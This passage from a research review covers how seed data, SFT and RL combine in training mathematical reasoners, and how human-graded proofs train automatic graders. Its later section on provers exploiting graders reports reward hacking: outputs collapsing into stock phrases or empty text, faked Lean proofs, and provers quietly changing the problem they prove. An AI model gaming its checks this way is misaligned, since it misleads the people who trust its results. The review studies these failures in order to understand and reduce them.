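Most experiments in the previous section compare one model before and after reinforcement learning (RL). Researchers can instead test what a seed contributes by changing the starting model and giving every version the same RL. These experiments show that the seed often matters a lot, especially for models that saw little mathematics in pretraining. But other models, such as Claude and DeepSeek-R1, wrote nearly all of the demonstrations, so the results apply to human-written seeds only by analogy.

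### Habits of checking and backtracking

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compared two base models with three billion parameters, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Both were trained on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The models started with similarly low scores, but after the same 250 steps of RL, Qwen scored about 60% and Llama about 30%.

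Another model counted four habits in the solutions: checking a result, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Before RL, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama, and its score rose as checking and backtracking became more common. That alone doesn't prove the habits caused the improvement, because the two models differ in many other ways.

The researchers therefore trained Llama on solutions that displayed all four habits, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote for 1,000 Countdown problems. After five passes over these solutions and the same RL, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. Training on solutions of the same length but filled with placeholder tokens left Llama at 30–35%, so extra length alone did not help.

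Demonstrations with wrong answers worked just as well as correct ones. For instance, a demonstration might contain the attempt 30 + 4 + 3 = 37, a remark that this is too high, and a step back to a final answer of 30 + 4 − 3 = 31, which is also wrong. Imitating this text still makes a model more likely to backtrack, and RL can then reward the attempts in which backtracking leads to the target. In the model that had learned all four habits, RL made checking and backtracking more frequent, while the less useful habits, setting subgoals and working backwards, became rarer.

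Countdown requires little mathematical knowledge, which is one reason the researchers chose it. A wrong solution can show a model how to search, but it can't supply a lemma the model doesn't know. The correctness of the seed may therefore matter much more for olympiad problems or research mathematics.

Existing human text may be a poor source of habits such as checking and backtracking. Gandhi and colleagues sampled 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical web pages and found little of either. Yu and colleagues cite work in which models trained on the shortest correct solutions failed to learn backtracking, while models trained with RL did.

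But the habits aren't enough by themselves. The full method in *Reasoning Curriculum* adds a stage of RL on mathematics alone between the cold start and the RL on mixed tasks. This stage raised the AIME 2024 score from 27.7% to 32.6% for Qwen3-4B and from 9.6% to 14.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. On questions about tables, Qwen backtracked about as often without the extra stage but scored lower. The paper suggests that a cold start quickly teaches the surface pattern of good reasoning, and that RL turns that pattern into better results.

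### How much prior exposure RL needs

Outsiders can't tell exactly which skills Qwen or Llama learned in pretraining, because their developers don't publish the full data. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by pretraining their own small models, with 100 million parameters, on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems. They controlled each problem's number of arithmetic operations and its setting, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. They counted a solution as correct only if the answer and every step were right.

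In one experiment, the pretraining data included problems with 2 to 20 operations in one setting, while any problems in a second setting had only two operations. The researchers then ran RL on 200,000 problems with up to 20 operations, half from each setting. When the second setting made up none of the pretraining data, or only 0.1%, the model did not learn to apply the longer calculations to it. With 1%, the model learned to solve even 20-operation problems in the second setting.

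The threshold in this experiment was therefore between 0.1% and 1%. If the percentages refer to tokens, 1% is about 100 million tokens, far more than a team of mathematicians could write. But the examples were extremely simple, and the model already knew how to carry out long calculations in the first setting, so it mainly had to learn how the second setting expressed the same relationships. A larger model, or a new setting with unfamiliar mathematics, could need a very different share.

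The difficulty of the RL problems also mattered. When pretraining covered problems with up to 10 operations, RL on problems with 11 to 14 helped the model solve problems with 15 to 20. The base model could solve some of the 11-to-14-operation problems given many attempts, so RL had successes to reward. The researchers recommend choosing problems that a model usually fails but sometimes solves, and updating the selection as the model improves.

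### Mid-training before RL

Zhang, Neubig and Yue also compared mid-training with RL, using the same amount of compute for each. In mid-training, the model continued to predict text, but only from problems with 11 to 14 operations. RL on the same problems takes a lot of compute because the model has to write several attempts at each. They estimate that one RL problem with six attempts uses as much compute as about 20,000 tokens of mid-training.

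The best division of compute between mid-training and RL depended on how many operations the problems required. Using 80% for mid-training and 20% for RL gave the best accuracy on problems with 11 to 14 operations. A larger share of RL worked better on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which neither stage included, and there mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8 percentage points. Imitation in mid-training was thus an efficient way to teach the skills in the examples, and RL was better at extending them.

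Gandhi and colleagues ran a similar test on Llama-3.2-3B, using 8.3 million tokens drawn from mathematical web pages. One version of the data had many examples of checking, backtracking and the other two habits, and a control version had few. After the same RL on Countdown, the model trained on the first version matched Qwen, while the control model improved only a little. The two versions had the same format and amount of text, so the habits probably made the difference.

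This experiment comes closest in this section to using human mathematics as the seed, because the source pages were ordinary web documents. But Qwen-2.5-32B rewrote them as questions, thoughts and answers, and for the rich version it was explicitly instructed to include the habits. The result therefore reflects both human content and machine-written reasoning.

According to Zhang, Neubig and Yue, *OctoThinker* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama models mid-trained on structured reasoning data could perform about as well after RL as stronger Qwen models. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' earlier finding that additional mathematical pretraining raised the level a small Llama model could reach. Much of Qwen's apparent advantage in RL may therefore come from the data it was trained on before RL.

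### A thousand demonstrations or 889,000

In 2025, Ye and colleagues (LIMO) and Muennighoff and colleagues (s1) fine-tuned models on only about a thousand carefully chosen examples. The idea behind LIMO's slogan, "less is more", is that a good base model has already learned the mathematics and needs only a few demonstrations to start using it. Yu and colleagues report that fewer than a thousand examples are often enough to improve reasoning substantially, and that ten were enough in an extreme case.

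Neither result shows that a small set is also the best preparation for RL. In *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on sets of 1,000 to 889,000 demonstrations and then running RL. They repeated the main experiments on Llama3.2-3B. The smallest set came from the s1 project. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the demonstrations, so the "expert" in the paper's title is a model.

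For Qwen, a curve fitted to the RL results gives an estimated ceiling, the score the model would approach with unlimited RL. The Llama figures are measured scores.

| Demonstrations | Qwen, best after SFT | Qwen, estimated ceiling after RL | Llama after SFT | Llama after SFT and RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 74.1 | About 77 | 24.2 | 25.0 |
| 102,000 on easy problems | 74.8 | 78.8 | 52.4 | 53.9 |
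| 102,000 on hard problems | 76.9 | 82.8 | 55.6 | 56.4 |
| 889,000 | 77.7 | 84.0 | 67.7 | 70.4 |

The scores are averages over 2,157 problems, about 60% of them school word problems from GSM8K, so they say little about olympiad mathematics.

The Qwen results explain why LIMO and s1 were so striking. The model scored 46.7 before any of this training, and 1,000 demonstrations raised its score by 27.4 points, to 74.1. The full set of 889,000 added only another 3.6 points, and training on it took about 75 times as much computing to reach 74.1.

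On Llama, a thousand demonstrations raised the score from 2.1 to 24.2, while the full set raised it to 67.7. A small seed seems to work well when the base model already knows much of the mathematics, and a weaker model has to learn more from the demonstrations. The Llama model was also less than half the size of the Qwen model, so the difference may not be due to pretraining alone.

Starting from a base model also matters. Deng and colleagues had found that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on R1's solutions to 1,000 hard questions made it worse. That model had already been fine-tuned, whereas Ding and colleagues started from the base version, which had much more to gain.

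Hard problems gave better results than easy ones on both models. For Qwen, 102,000 demonstrations on hard problems had the same estimated ceiling, 82.8, as 440,000 on randomly chosen problems. The hard solutions were more than twice as long on average, so the smaller set contained about half as much text. However, that estimate comes from one checkpoint, a version of the model saved during SFT. The checkpoints just before and after it had ceilings of 77.8 and 80.3, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

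### Dividing the score between SFT and RL

Ding and colleagues write the final score as a sum of three parts:

final score = base score + SFT gain + RL gain.

The SFT gain is the improvement from the base model to the fine-tuned model, and the RL gain is any further improvement after that. In the main comparison on Qwen2.5-7B, RL alone reached about 71.5, SFT alone 76.9, and SFT followed by RL 78.1.

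| Training | Base score | SFT gain | RL gain | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL alone | 46.7 | 0 | 24.8 | 71.5 |
| SFT alone | 46.7 | 30.2 | 0 | 76.9 |
| SFT, then RL | 46.7 | 30.2 | 1.2 | 78.1 |

In the combined run, SFT accounts for 96% of the improvement, but RL can also teach the model a lot, since it added 24.8 points on its own. The two stages can produce much of the same improvement, and the 96% figure counts that shared part toward SFT because SFT comes first. Leaving out one stage at a time gives a more useful comparison. Without SFT, the final score would be 6.6 points lower, and without RL it would be 1.2 points lower.

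These runs had unequal resources. SFT used 889,000 demonstrations and roughly 1,000 exaFLOPs of compute (one exaFLOP is 10^18 arithmetic operations). RL alone used about 37,000 problems and came close to its limit within 25 exaFLOPs. The SFT gain also reflects DeepSeek-R1's own RL, so the 30.2 points measure the value of very large-scale distillation.

The paper's figures are also not fully consistent. An appendix gives a score of 77.7 for the SFT checkpoint from which RL started, which would reduce the RL gain to 0.4 points. For RL alone, the estimated ceiling is 74.3 in the text but 77.3 in the appendix, where the starting score and gain add up to 72.0. The small differences between methods are therefore less reliable than the large gain over the base model.

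The same calculation on Llama3.2-3B gives a more extreme result. RL alone raised the score from 2.1 to 3.0. SFT alone raised it to 67.7, and the same type of RL after SFT added one point. The base model solved so few problems that RL had almost nothing to reward. The demonstrations were therefore close to indispensable, which is consistent with the claim about expert data, although they came from a model rather than human experts.

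### When to switch to RL

After choosing the demonstrations, a developer has to decide how long to train on them. Ding and colleagues saved checkpoints throughout SFT and started RL from each. To predict when best to switch to RL, they tracked the imitation loss on 199 held-out solutions. This validation loss falls while the model learns patterns that carry over to new solutions, and rises when it starts to memorise the training set.

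They recommend switching from SFT to RL once the validation loss is within 2% of its lowest value. A slightly later switch can also work, but once the loss has risen 10% above its minimum, RL improves the model much less. On the easy problems, continuing SFT beyond that point sharply lowered the estimated ceiling.

Longer SFT usually raises the score from which RL starts, but it reduces how much RL can add, so the best time to switch depends on both effects. With the full set of 889,000 demonstrations, an early checkpoint scored 69.2, with an estimated RL gain of 13.4 points. A checkpoint with 20 times as much SFT scored 77.3, with an estimated RL gain of 6.7 points. The higher starting score outweighed the smaller RL gain, so waiting raised the estimated ceiling by about 1.5 points.

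The curve behind these ceilings is

score = S + G / (1 + (C/x)^B),

where S is the score after SFT, G is the largest possible RL gain, x is the computing spent on RL, C is the amount needed for half the gain, and B controls how steeply the score rises. For the later checkpoint, S is 77.3, G is 6.7, C is 16 exaFLOPs and B is 1.6. The predicted score is 80.7 after 16 exaFLOPs of RL and 83.8 after 160. It approaches 84.0 but never quite reaches it, and no model in the experiment had that measured score.

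The fitted curves typically differed from later measurements by 0.9 points, so a difference of 1.5 points between two ceilings isn't strong evidence. The ceilings also don't rise steadily with more SFT. The early checkpoint's ceiling was 82.5, while those of the next four ranged from 80.1 to 81.0. A developer with limited computing could reasonably switch to reinforcement learning early. Yu and colleagues cite the paper as support for using early checkpoints, although its own advice is to wait.

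The evidence for waiting is better on Llama3.2-3B, where the comparison uses measured scores. The best checkpoint in the recommended range reached 70.4 after RL, compared with 65.5 for the best checkpoint before that range.

### Why a high score after SFT can mislead

A fine-tuned model with a lower score can be a better starting point for RL than one with a higher score. Suppose one model always solves the same 60% of a set of problems and never solves the rest, while another solves each problem half of the time. The first model scores higher, 60% to 50%, but it would learn nothing from GRPO, because the attempts in each group all succeed or all fail. Nearly every group of 16 attempts by the second model contains both successes and failures, so RL can improve it on every problem.

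Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, found that this kind of mismatch is common. They trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, using more than a million GPU-hours. In one set of experiments with Llama3-8B-Instruct, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the score after RL.

Models that trained on the same demonstrations for up to eight passes scored higher after SFT than models that made two passes, but lower after RL. Mistral-NeMo-12B's SFT score kept improving for up to four passes, but its final score stopped improving after two. SFT greatly raised Qwen3-4B's score before RL but lowered its score after RL.

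Repeated imitation probably does this by making the model's attempts too similar. In the counting problem, many passes over the same solution might raise the probability of the minus sign to 99%, so the model almost never tries a different valid method. RL then has fewer alternatives to select from.

The choice of demonstrations can cause the same problem. When Kang and colleagues trained models only on the shortest demonstrations, scores rose quickly because short solutions were closer to what the models already wrote. But after RL, these models did worse than ones trained on a random selection of lengths. A team that handles only SFT and chooses its data by the score after SFT could therefore make the final model worse.

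Some repetition is still useful. In most of the experiments, two passes over half of the examples gave better results than one pass over all of them, both before and after RL. If this also holds for human solutions, a developer could save money by commissioning fewer solutions and training on each one twice.

Kang and colleagues found that validation loss and pass@k at a large k are better predictors of the final result. In the example above, pass@16 is still 60% for the first model but almost 100% for the second. The two predictors explained up to 50 percentage points more of the variation in final results. Ding and colleagues independently found that datasets with a lower minimum validation loss led to better results after RL for both Qwen and Llama, though they compared only a handful of datasets.

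### Mixing imitation and RL

Some methods combine SFT and RL instead of finishing SFT first. LUFFY, by Yan and colleagues, adds an expert solution to the model's own attempts in each GRPO group. A common setup has seven attempts by the model and one expert solution. If all seven attempts fail, the mean reward is 1/8. LUFFY subtracts this mean without dividing by the standard deviation, so the expert solution gets an advantage of 0.875 and each failed attempt gets −0.125. The model can therefore learn from a problem it has never solved.

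ReLIFT alternates between RL and imitation of expert solutions to problems the model couldn't solve. SRFT adds an imitation loss to every RL update and weights it by how uncertain the model is. Both methods reportedly gave better results than SFT followed by RL.

Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) found in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* that much of this advantage came from faulty comparisons. Training software often splits a batch of demonstrations into smaller pieces and adds up the updates from each. An error introduced in September 2024 into DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, meant that only the first piece counted in some configurations. If a batch were split into eight equal pieces, the model would learn from only one eighth of it.

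Some programs also had a smaller error, in which they averaged the loss within each piece and then averaged those averages. If one piece has 1,000 tokens and another has 9,000, each token in the first then counts nine times as much. Correcting both errors raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B after SFT from 48.3 to 54.0. The mixed methods ran on other software without the DeepSpeed error, so that error lowered only the scores of the SFT models they were compared with. SRFT's comparison had a different weakness, because its SFT model used a learning rate one tenth as high as the others.

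Limozin and colleagues then compared the methods using about 46,000 problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. The Qwen scores are averages over six mathematical tests, and the Llama scores are averages over five of those six. The SRFT scores are the ones its developers reported.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| LUFFY | 46.3 | 14.4 |
| ReLIFT | 48.8 | 15.6 |
| SRFT | 53.2 | 16.2 |
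| SFT alone | 52.2 | 33.9 |
| SFT, then RL | 57.0 | 43.7 |

LUFFY scored lower in this rerun than in its developers' test on Qwen, where it scored 50.1, but corrected SFT alone beat both scores. SRFT remained slightly better than the standard sequence on tests outside mathematics.

The Llama results show why the order matters. The model trained with SFT first solved about 60% of its training problems when RL began, so it received frequent rewards. With LUFFY and ReLIFT, the model started near zero and never exceeded 30% in 500 steps. Both methods had to train it in basic mathematics and improve it through RL at the same time, while most of its own attempts still failed.

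SFT followed by RL can also require less compute. With 50 steps of RL instead of 500, the Qwen model still averaged 55.6, and its whole training used a little over half as much compute as LUFFY's. SFT provided most of the improvement, and the short RL stage added 3.4 points.

Limozin and colleagues note that a mixed method might still help after proper SFT. Ding and colleagues tried this on Qwen2.5-7B and found that RL alone worked better than the mixed method as a second stage. Their RL algorithm skips groups in which all attempts succeed or all fail. Ordinary GRPO collapsed when started from the same checkpoint, so a good seed doesn't guarantee stable RL.

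### Which results hold beyond Qwen

The models in these experiments have at most 12 billion parameters, and many belong to the Qwen family. Some results also hold for other families, while others come from a single model or an artificial task.

| Finding | Models tested |
|---|---|
| SFT followed by RL beats mixed methods | Qwen and Llama, in two separate studies |
| The score after SFT is an unreliable guide to the score after RL | Llama, Mistral and Qwen |
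| More demonstrations improve the final result | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3.2-3B and Mistral-NeMo-12B, but not Qwen3-4B |
| Teaching checking and backtracking makes RL more effective | Mainly Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown |
| 102,000 hard demonstrations can match 440,000 random ones | Qwen2.5-7B, using estimated ceilings |
| About 1% prior exposure is enough for RL | Artificial models with 100 million parameters |

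Qwen3-4B is the main exception to the benefits of SFT. Kang and colleagues found that additional demonstrations greatly improved its score after SFT but left its score after RL unchanged. In *Reasoning Curriculum*, a cold start helped the model, but less than it helped Llama-3.1-8B. The two projects used different demonstrations and RL problems, which may explain the disagreement. Qwen3-4B may also have already learned in pretraining most of what the demonstrations could teach it.

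## Human-graded proofs and the training of automatic graders

In most of the seed experiments, the solver trained on expert solutions, and its reward came from comparing its final answer with an answer key. A proof in ordinary prose can't be graded that way. Instead, experts can grade a set of proofs, and a model can learn to grade from their grades. This model supplies the reward for reinforcement learning (RL), so the experts' judgment influences the prover even if nobody writes a proof for it to imitate.

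Even on problems that have final answers, grading against an answer key can reward faulty work, as with the solution about the town of 900 people, in which two mistakes cancelled out. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models rewarded only for final answers often write invalid proofs and tend to accept wrong proofs, even ones with obvious flaws.

Learned graders are more prone than rule-based checkers to accept wrong answers. In a test on MATH-500 described in *Checking the Checkers*, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct responses but accepted no wrong ones. A language model rejected 16.2% of the correct responses and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones. Accepting wrong answers is more dangerous in RL than rejecting correct ones, because training makes the model produce more of whatever the grader accepts.

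### PRM800K and the grading of single steps

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people grade a GPT-4-based model's solutions to problems from the MATH dataset one step at a time. The labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first negative one. They knew the correct final answer but had no reference solution. To qualify for the main phase, they had to agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions.

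The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Most of the solutions had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current version of the grader, so these solutions each contained a mistake the grader had missed. In a smaller simulation, where a large model replaced the human labellers, choosing solutions this way was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing them at random.

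The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4 to predict the labels. A solution's score is the product of the probabilities that its steps are correct. If nine steps have a probability of 0.99 and one has 0.2, the score is about 0.18, so one doubtful step is enough to give a solution a low score. Choosing among up to 1,860 solutions per problem, this grader picked one with the right answer on 78.2% of 500 held-out problems. On newer science and mathematics exam questions, it reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a grader trained only on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote.

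Lightman and colleagues never trained the solver against this grader. Their result shows that the grader chose well among existing solutions, which is easier than grading a solver that is being trained to score highly. *Checking the Checkers* cites an estimate that about 20% of the labels are wrong. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that later projects generated step labels automatically or obtained them from formal tools, and that a learned step grader can still be gamed.

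### DeepSeekMath-V2 step by step

DeepSeek's researchers extended human grading from single steps to whole proofs, and used the resulting grader for RL. They collected 17,503 competition problems from the AoPS website, most of them from olympiads and team selection tests, and had a model write and revise proofs. Mathematical experts scored a random sample of these proofs on three levels:

- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
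- 0.5 for sound overall logic with minor errors or omitted details
- 0 for a fatal error or a critical gap

The grader began as a model already fine-tuned on mathematics and code. It read a problem and a proof, listed any faults and gave a score. If the expert's score was s and the grader's was s′, its reward was

1 − |s′ − s|,

provided that it kept to the required format. A grader that gave 1 to a proof the experts had scored 0.5 therefore earned 0.5.

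This reward has two loopholes. If the three expert scores were equally common, a grader could earn 2/3 on average by giving every proof 0.5. *V_1* (2026), which trains one model both to solve problems and to judge solutions, describes a similar collapse in which the judge gives every solution a middling score. The other loophole, which concerned DeepSeek, is that a grader could give a flawed proof the right score while inventing a fault.

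The experts therefore also scored the grader's written analyses, again from 0 to 1, and the team trained a second model to predict those scores. This model checks whether the reported faults exist and justify the grader's score, a step called meta-verification. The team multiplied the grader's reward by the second model's score. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grader's scores remained as accurate as before. The quality figures come from the same model that was used in the reward, so they are weaker evidence than a new expert review would be.

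The prover started from the grader's parameters, and its reward came from the grader. It had to write a proof followed by an assessment of that proof. With s now the grader's score for the proof, s′ the prover's own score and m the mark for its assessment, the reward was

0.76 s + 0.24 (1 − |s′ − s|) m.

The table assumes that m is 1 for an accurate assessment and 0 for one that overlooks a fault.

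| Proof | Prover's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1.00 |
| Minor errors | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Minor errors | 1 | 0.38 |
| Fatal error | 0 | 0.24 |
| Fatal error | 1 | 0 |

Admitting a fault always pays better than hiding it, and repairing the fault pays best.

As the prover improved, its mistakes became harder to find and grading by hand took longer. The team first gave the experts several machine-written analyses of each proof, so that they could check suspected faults instead of searching for them. It then automated the whole procedure. The grader analysed each proof many times, and further checks tested every fault it reported. If the checks confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If they confirmed none of the reported faults, the proof received a score of 1. The team discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts.

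In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues write that these labels agreed well with expert judgment but give no figure. If every analysis misses the same fault in a proof, the automatic label gives that proof a score of 1, and the next grader learns to accept it.

The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO. At the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, it solved four and earned partial credit on another. Both results were gold-medal level. On the 2024 Putnam competition, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human contestant scored 90. Mathematical experts graded the proofs. For each problem, the system began with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds.

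These results show that a learned grader can support RL on olympiad proofs. It is less clear how much the expert grades contributed, because the paper doesn't state how many proofs the experts scored and doesn't report a training run without their scores.

### What two thousand expert grades can add

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, measured the value of expert grades more directly. Experts with doctoral-level training examined model-written proofs of university mathematics, marked every error and identified the fatal ones. The team used RL to train a 35-billion-parameter grader on about 2,000 of these annotations, then tested it on 94 other proofs.

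| Grader | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.4% | 23.9% |
| RL on expert verdicts and analyses | 27.9% | 33.9% |
| With additional hard annotated proofs | 20.2% | 43.2% |
| With about 1,200 repaired proofs | 23.0% | 18.6% |
| Accepting only if eight checks agree | 15.0% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.5 at its highest setting | 20.0% | 36.8% |

Training on the hard proofs made the grader too strict because most of them were wrong. To correct this, the team had models repair flawed proofs using the experts' suggestions, then added the repaired proofs as examples of correct work. The final grader did better than GPT-5.5 on both kinds of error. The test was small, but it suggests that a few thousand careful grades can greatly improve a grader that can already do the mathematics.

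Other successors in 2026 relied more on existing models. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* largely kept DeepSeek's reward but dropped the self-assessment part. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* reused DeepSeek's settings for generating and checking proofs in its own tests.

In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a prover with only four billion parameters. For each problem, Gemini 3 Pro wrote a rubric that divides seven points among the milestones of a proof. One rubric gives one point for an inequality, four for showing that a sequence is bounded and two for showing that it repeats. GPT-OSS-20B then graded the prover's attempts. Because attempts can earn partial credit, the prover can learn from a group of them even if none is a complete proof.

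Before RL, the small model was trained to imitate 7,500 proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2, so expert grades had already influenced it indirectly. The contributions of imitation and RL varied widely across tests.

| Test | Starting model | After imitation | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-ProofBench | 20.4% | 39.5% | 40.0% |
| ProofBench | 19.5% | 33.3% | 44.9% |
| IMO-AnswerBench (final answers) | 55.8% | 57.5% | 67.5% |

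Imitation produced almost the whole gain on the first test, and RL most of it on the last.

### When most accepted proofs are wrong

If correct proofs are rare, most of the proofs a grader accepts can be wrong even when its error rates are low. Suppose a prover writes 10,000 proofs, of which 1% are correct, and the grader accepts 90% of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones. It then accepts 90 correct proofs and 495 wrong ones.

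| | Written | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct proofs | 100 | 90 |
| Wrong proofs | 9,900 | 495 |
| Total | 10,000 | 585 |

Of the 585 proofs that pass, 495 (about 85%) are wrong, but RL would reward all 585. In a group of 16 attempts where only one passes, GRPO gives that attempt an advantage of 3.87 whether or not it is correct.

If half of the 10,000 proofs were correct, the same grader would pass 4,500 correct and 250 wrong ones, so only about 5% of the passed proofs would be wrong. An imperfect grader is therefore far more useful when the prover is competent, which is another reason to improve the prover by imitation, or to start on easier problems, before running RL on hard ones.

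Actual error rates are often higher than in this example. Kong and colleagues gave 888 expert-graded proofs to leading models of mid-2026.

| Model | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest setting | 26.7% | 21.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.0% | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.1% | 3.6% |

If 1% of the proofs were correct and a grader had GPT-5.5's error rates, 97% of the proofs it passed would be wrong. The models sometimes reached the right verdict for the wrong reason. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected 70.6% of the wrong proofs, but its explanation matched the experts' analysis for only 55.8%.

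Repeated checks help if their mistakes are independent. In the example with 1% correct proofs, requiring a proof to pass two independent checks would reduce the share of wrong proofs among those accepted from 85% to 23%, and a third would reduce it to under 2%. But models tend to miss the same faults. *Checking the Checkers* cites an estimate that nine leading models acting as judges provide only about as much information as two independent votes.

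The grading panel in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* accepted a proof only if all 16 of its judgments were full marks. In an audit of 300 proofs, chosen to include many convincing ones, the panel accepted 1.1% of the wrong proofs and rejected 81.3% of the correct ones. The high rejection rate was tolerable because the search could return to a rejected proof, but accepting a wrong proof ended the search. Of the 25 proofs the panel accepted, 23 got full marks from a separate jury of three models. One got zero because it relied on an invalid symmetry argument and an explicit counterexample refuted its answer. That proof had received full marks in all 24 earlier judgments, including eight from a third model outside the panel.

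### How a prover learns to exploit a grader

RL makes a grader's errors worse when the prover can learn to trigger them. Random errors do surprisingly little harm. In one experiment reviewed in *Checking the Checkers*, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the training questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. In another, on arithmetic tasks, the grader accepted any response containing the word "python", and accuracy after training was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct grader.

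Graders can have such loopholes without anyone planting them. Some language models used as graders accept a response that contains only a generic opening phrase. In one training run, 94% of a solver's outputs turned into the words "Thought Process:". In another experiment, five of ten runs on MATH problems collapsed, mostly into empty responses. A third team used a step grader to score whole solutions, and its small model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71% to 31%. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports a controlled task in which RL raised the grader's acceptance rate from 69.5% to 99.4% while the share of correct responses fell from 30.5% to 2.2%.

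A stronger prover can also exploit a grader with arguments that look more like mathematics. *QED* (2026), which describes a system for open problems, reports that models sometimes changed the problem slightly, for example by strengthening an assumption or restricting it to a special case, and then proved the new version. Every line of such a proof can be correct, so a grader that looks only for faulty steps will miss the change.

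Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) explain in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that a grader can become less reliable during training because the prover's output moves steadily away from the fixed set of examples the grader learned from. In one study outside RL, a grader without reference answers correctly rejected 68% of wrong responses from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. DeepSeek addresses this problem by repeatedly retraining its grader, although the new labels came partly from the old grader.

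Better graders reduce exploitation. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a weak and a strong grader on medical and scientific questions. True performance peaked at step 200 with the weak grader but kept improving to the end of training with the strong one. One team retrained a grader on the tricks that had worked against it. This prevented all the collapses in the team's tests, but a new search still found tricks that worked 9% to 31% of the time.

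In the artificial arithmetic tasks, a perfect grader had to replace the faulty one at every second step to prevent collapse. If this also holds for proofs, a few spot checks by mathematicians would not protect a training run with a serious loophole.

A prover doesn't necessarily learn to exploit its grader, however. An experienced evaluator read a sample of QED-Nano's proofs and found no clear sign of exploitation. Gemini 3 Pro, which graded the final tests, occasionally gave grades that were a little too high, but its grade was far from the evaluator's on only one problem, where the evaluator found an algebraic error and too many gaps in a long calculation. But QED-Nano had trained against a different grader, GPT-OSS-20B, and a trick that worked only on that grader would have earned no credit from Gemini.

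### Lean as the grader

Lean avoids most of these problems because its kernel doesn't accept a persuasive phrase or an empty response as a proof. But a mistranslated statement can still make the reward unreliable. If a translator turns "for every n greater than 3" into "for every n that is greater than 5 and less than 3", the theorem becomes trivially true, because no such n exists. *Checking the Checkers* audited five formal benchmarks and recorded 4,833 problems, including empty statements of this kind and others that no one could prove.

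The program around the kernel can have loopholes too. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) reports that the pass rate on training problems surged around step 80 of RL. The model had learned to fake proofs using commands and helper definitions that the system let it add to the proof file. The team wrote a program that checks the structure of each proof for such tricks, and training with the repaired reward produced more valid proofs.

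Such repairs tend to last longer in Lean than in a learned grader, because a fixed rule blocks the same trick every time. Lean also needs less human review, because a person has to check each formal statement only once, however many proofs of it the model submits, while every prose proof needs its own review. The main drawback is the need for auto-formalization, since each problem must first be translated faithfully into Lean.

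### Can experts grade proofs beyond their own ability?

Experts disagree even about proofs of problems with known solutions. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, put deliberate errors into solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and had two annotators grade 48 of them from 0 to 7. The annotators gave the same mark to 58% of the solutions and came within one point of each other on 85%. Their grades still matched each other more closely than any of the 20 tested models' grades matched the human ones.

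Agreement is higher when graders only have to accept or reject a proof. Ospanov and colleagues cite about 90.4% agreement for competitions graded this way. If two graders err independently at the same rate e, they agree with probability (1 − e)² + e², so 90.4% agreement implies an error rate of about 5% each. This is close to the error rate of the grader in the worked example, so a single expert's verdict is a noisy label. Major competitions reduce this error by using several graders, a marking scheme and discussion of disagreements, but doing this for thousands of training proofs is expensive.

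There is also good evidence that people can judge work they couldn't have produced. Checking a proof is usually easier than finding it, and a reader can spot a gap without knowing how to fill it. The experts who graded DeepSeekMath-V2's Putnam proofs were judging a performance no contestant had matched. But they had much more time than the contestants, and the solutions were already known, so they may have been able to write the proofs themselves.

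The human experts who officially graded the 2026 IMO were still slightly stricter than several leading models on the two proofs that earned the Nemotron system only one point each. The system's own graders gave the two proofs about two points more in total, as did the separate jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8.

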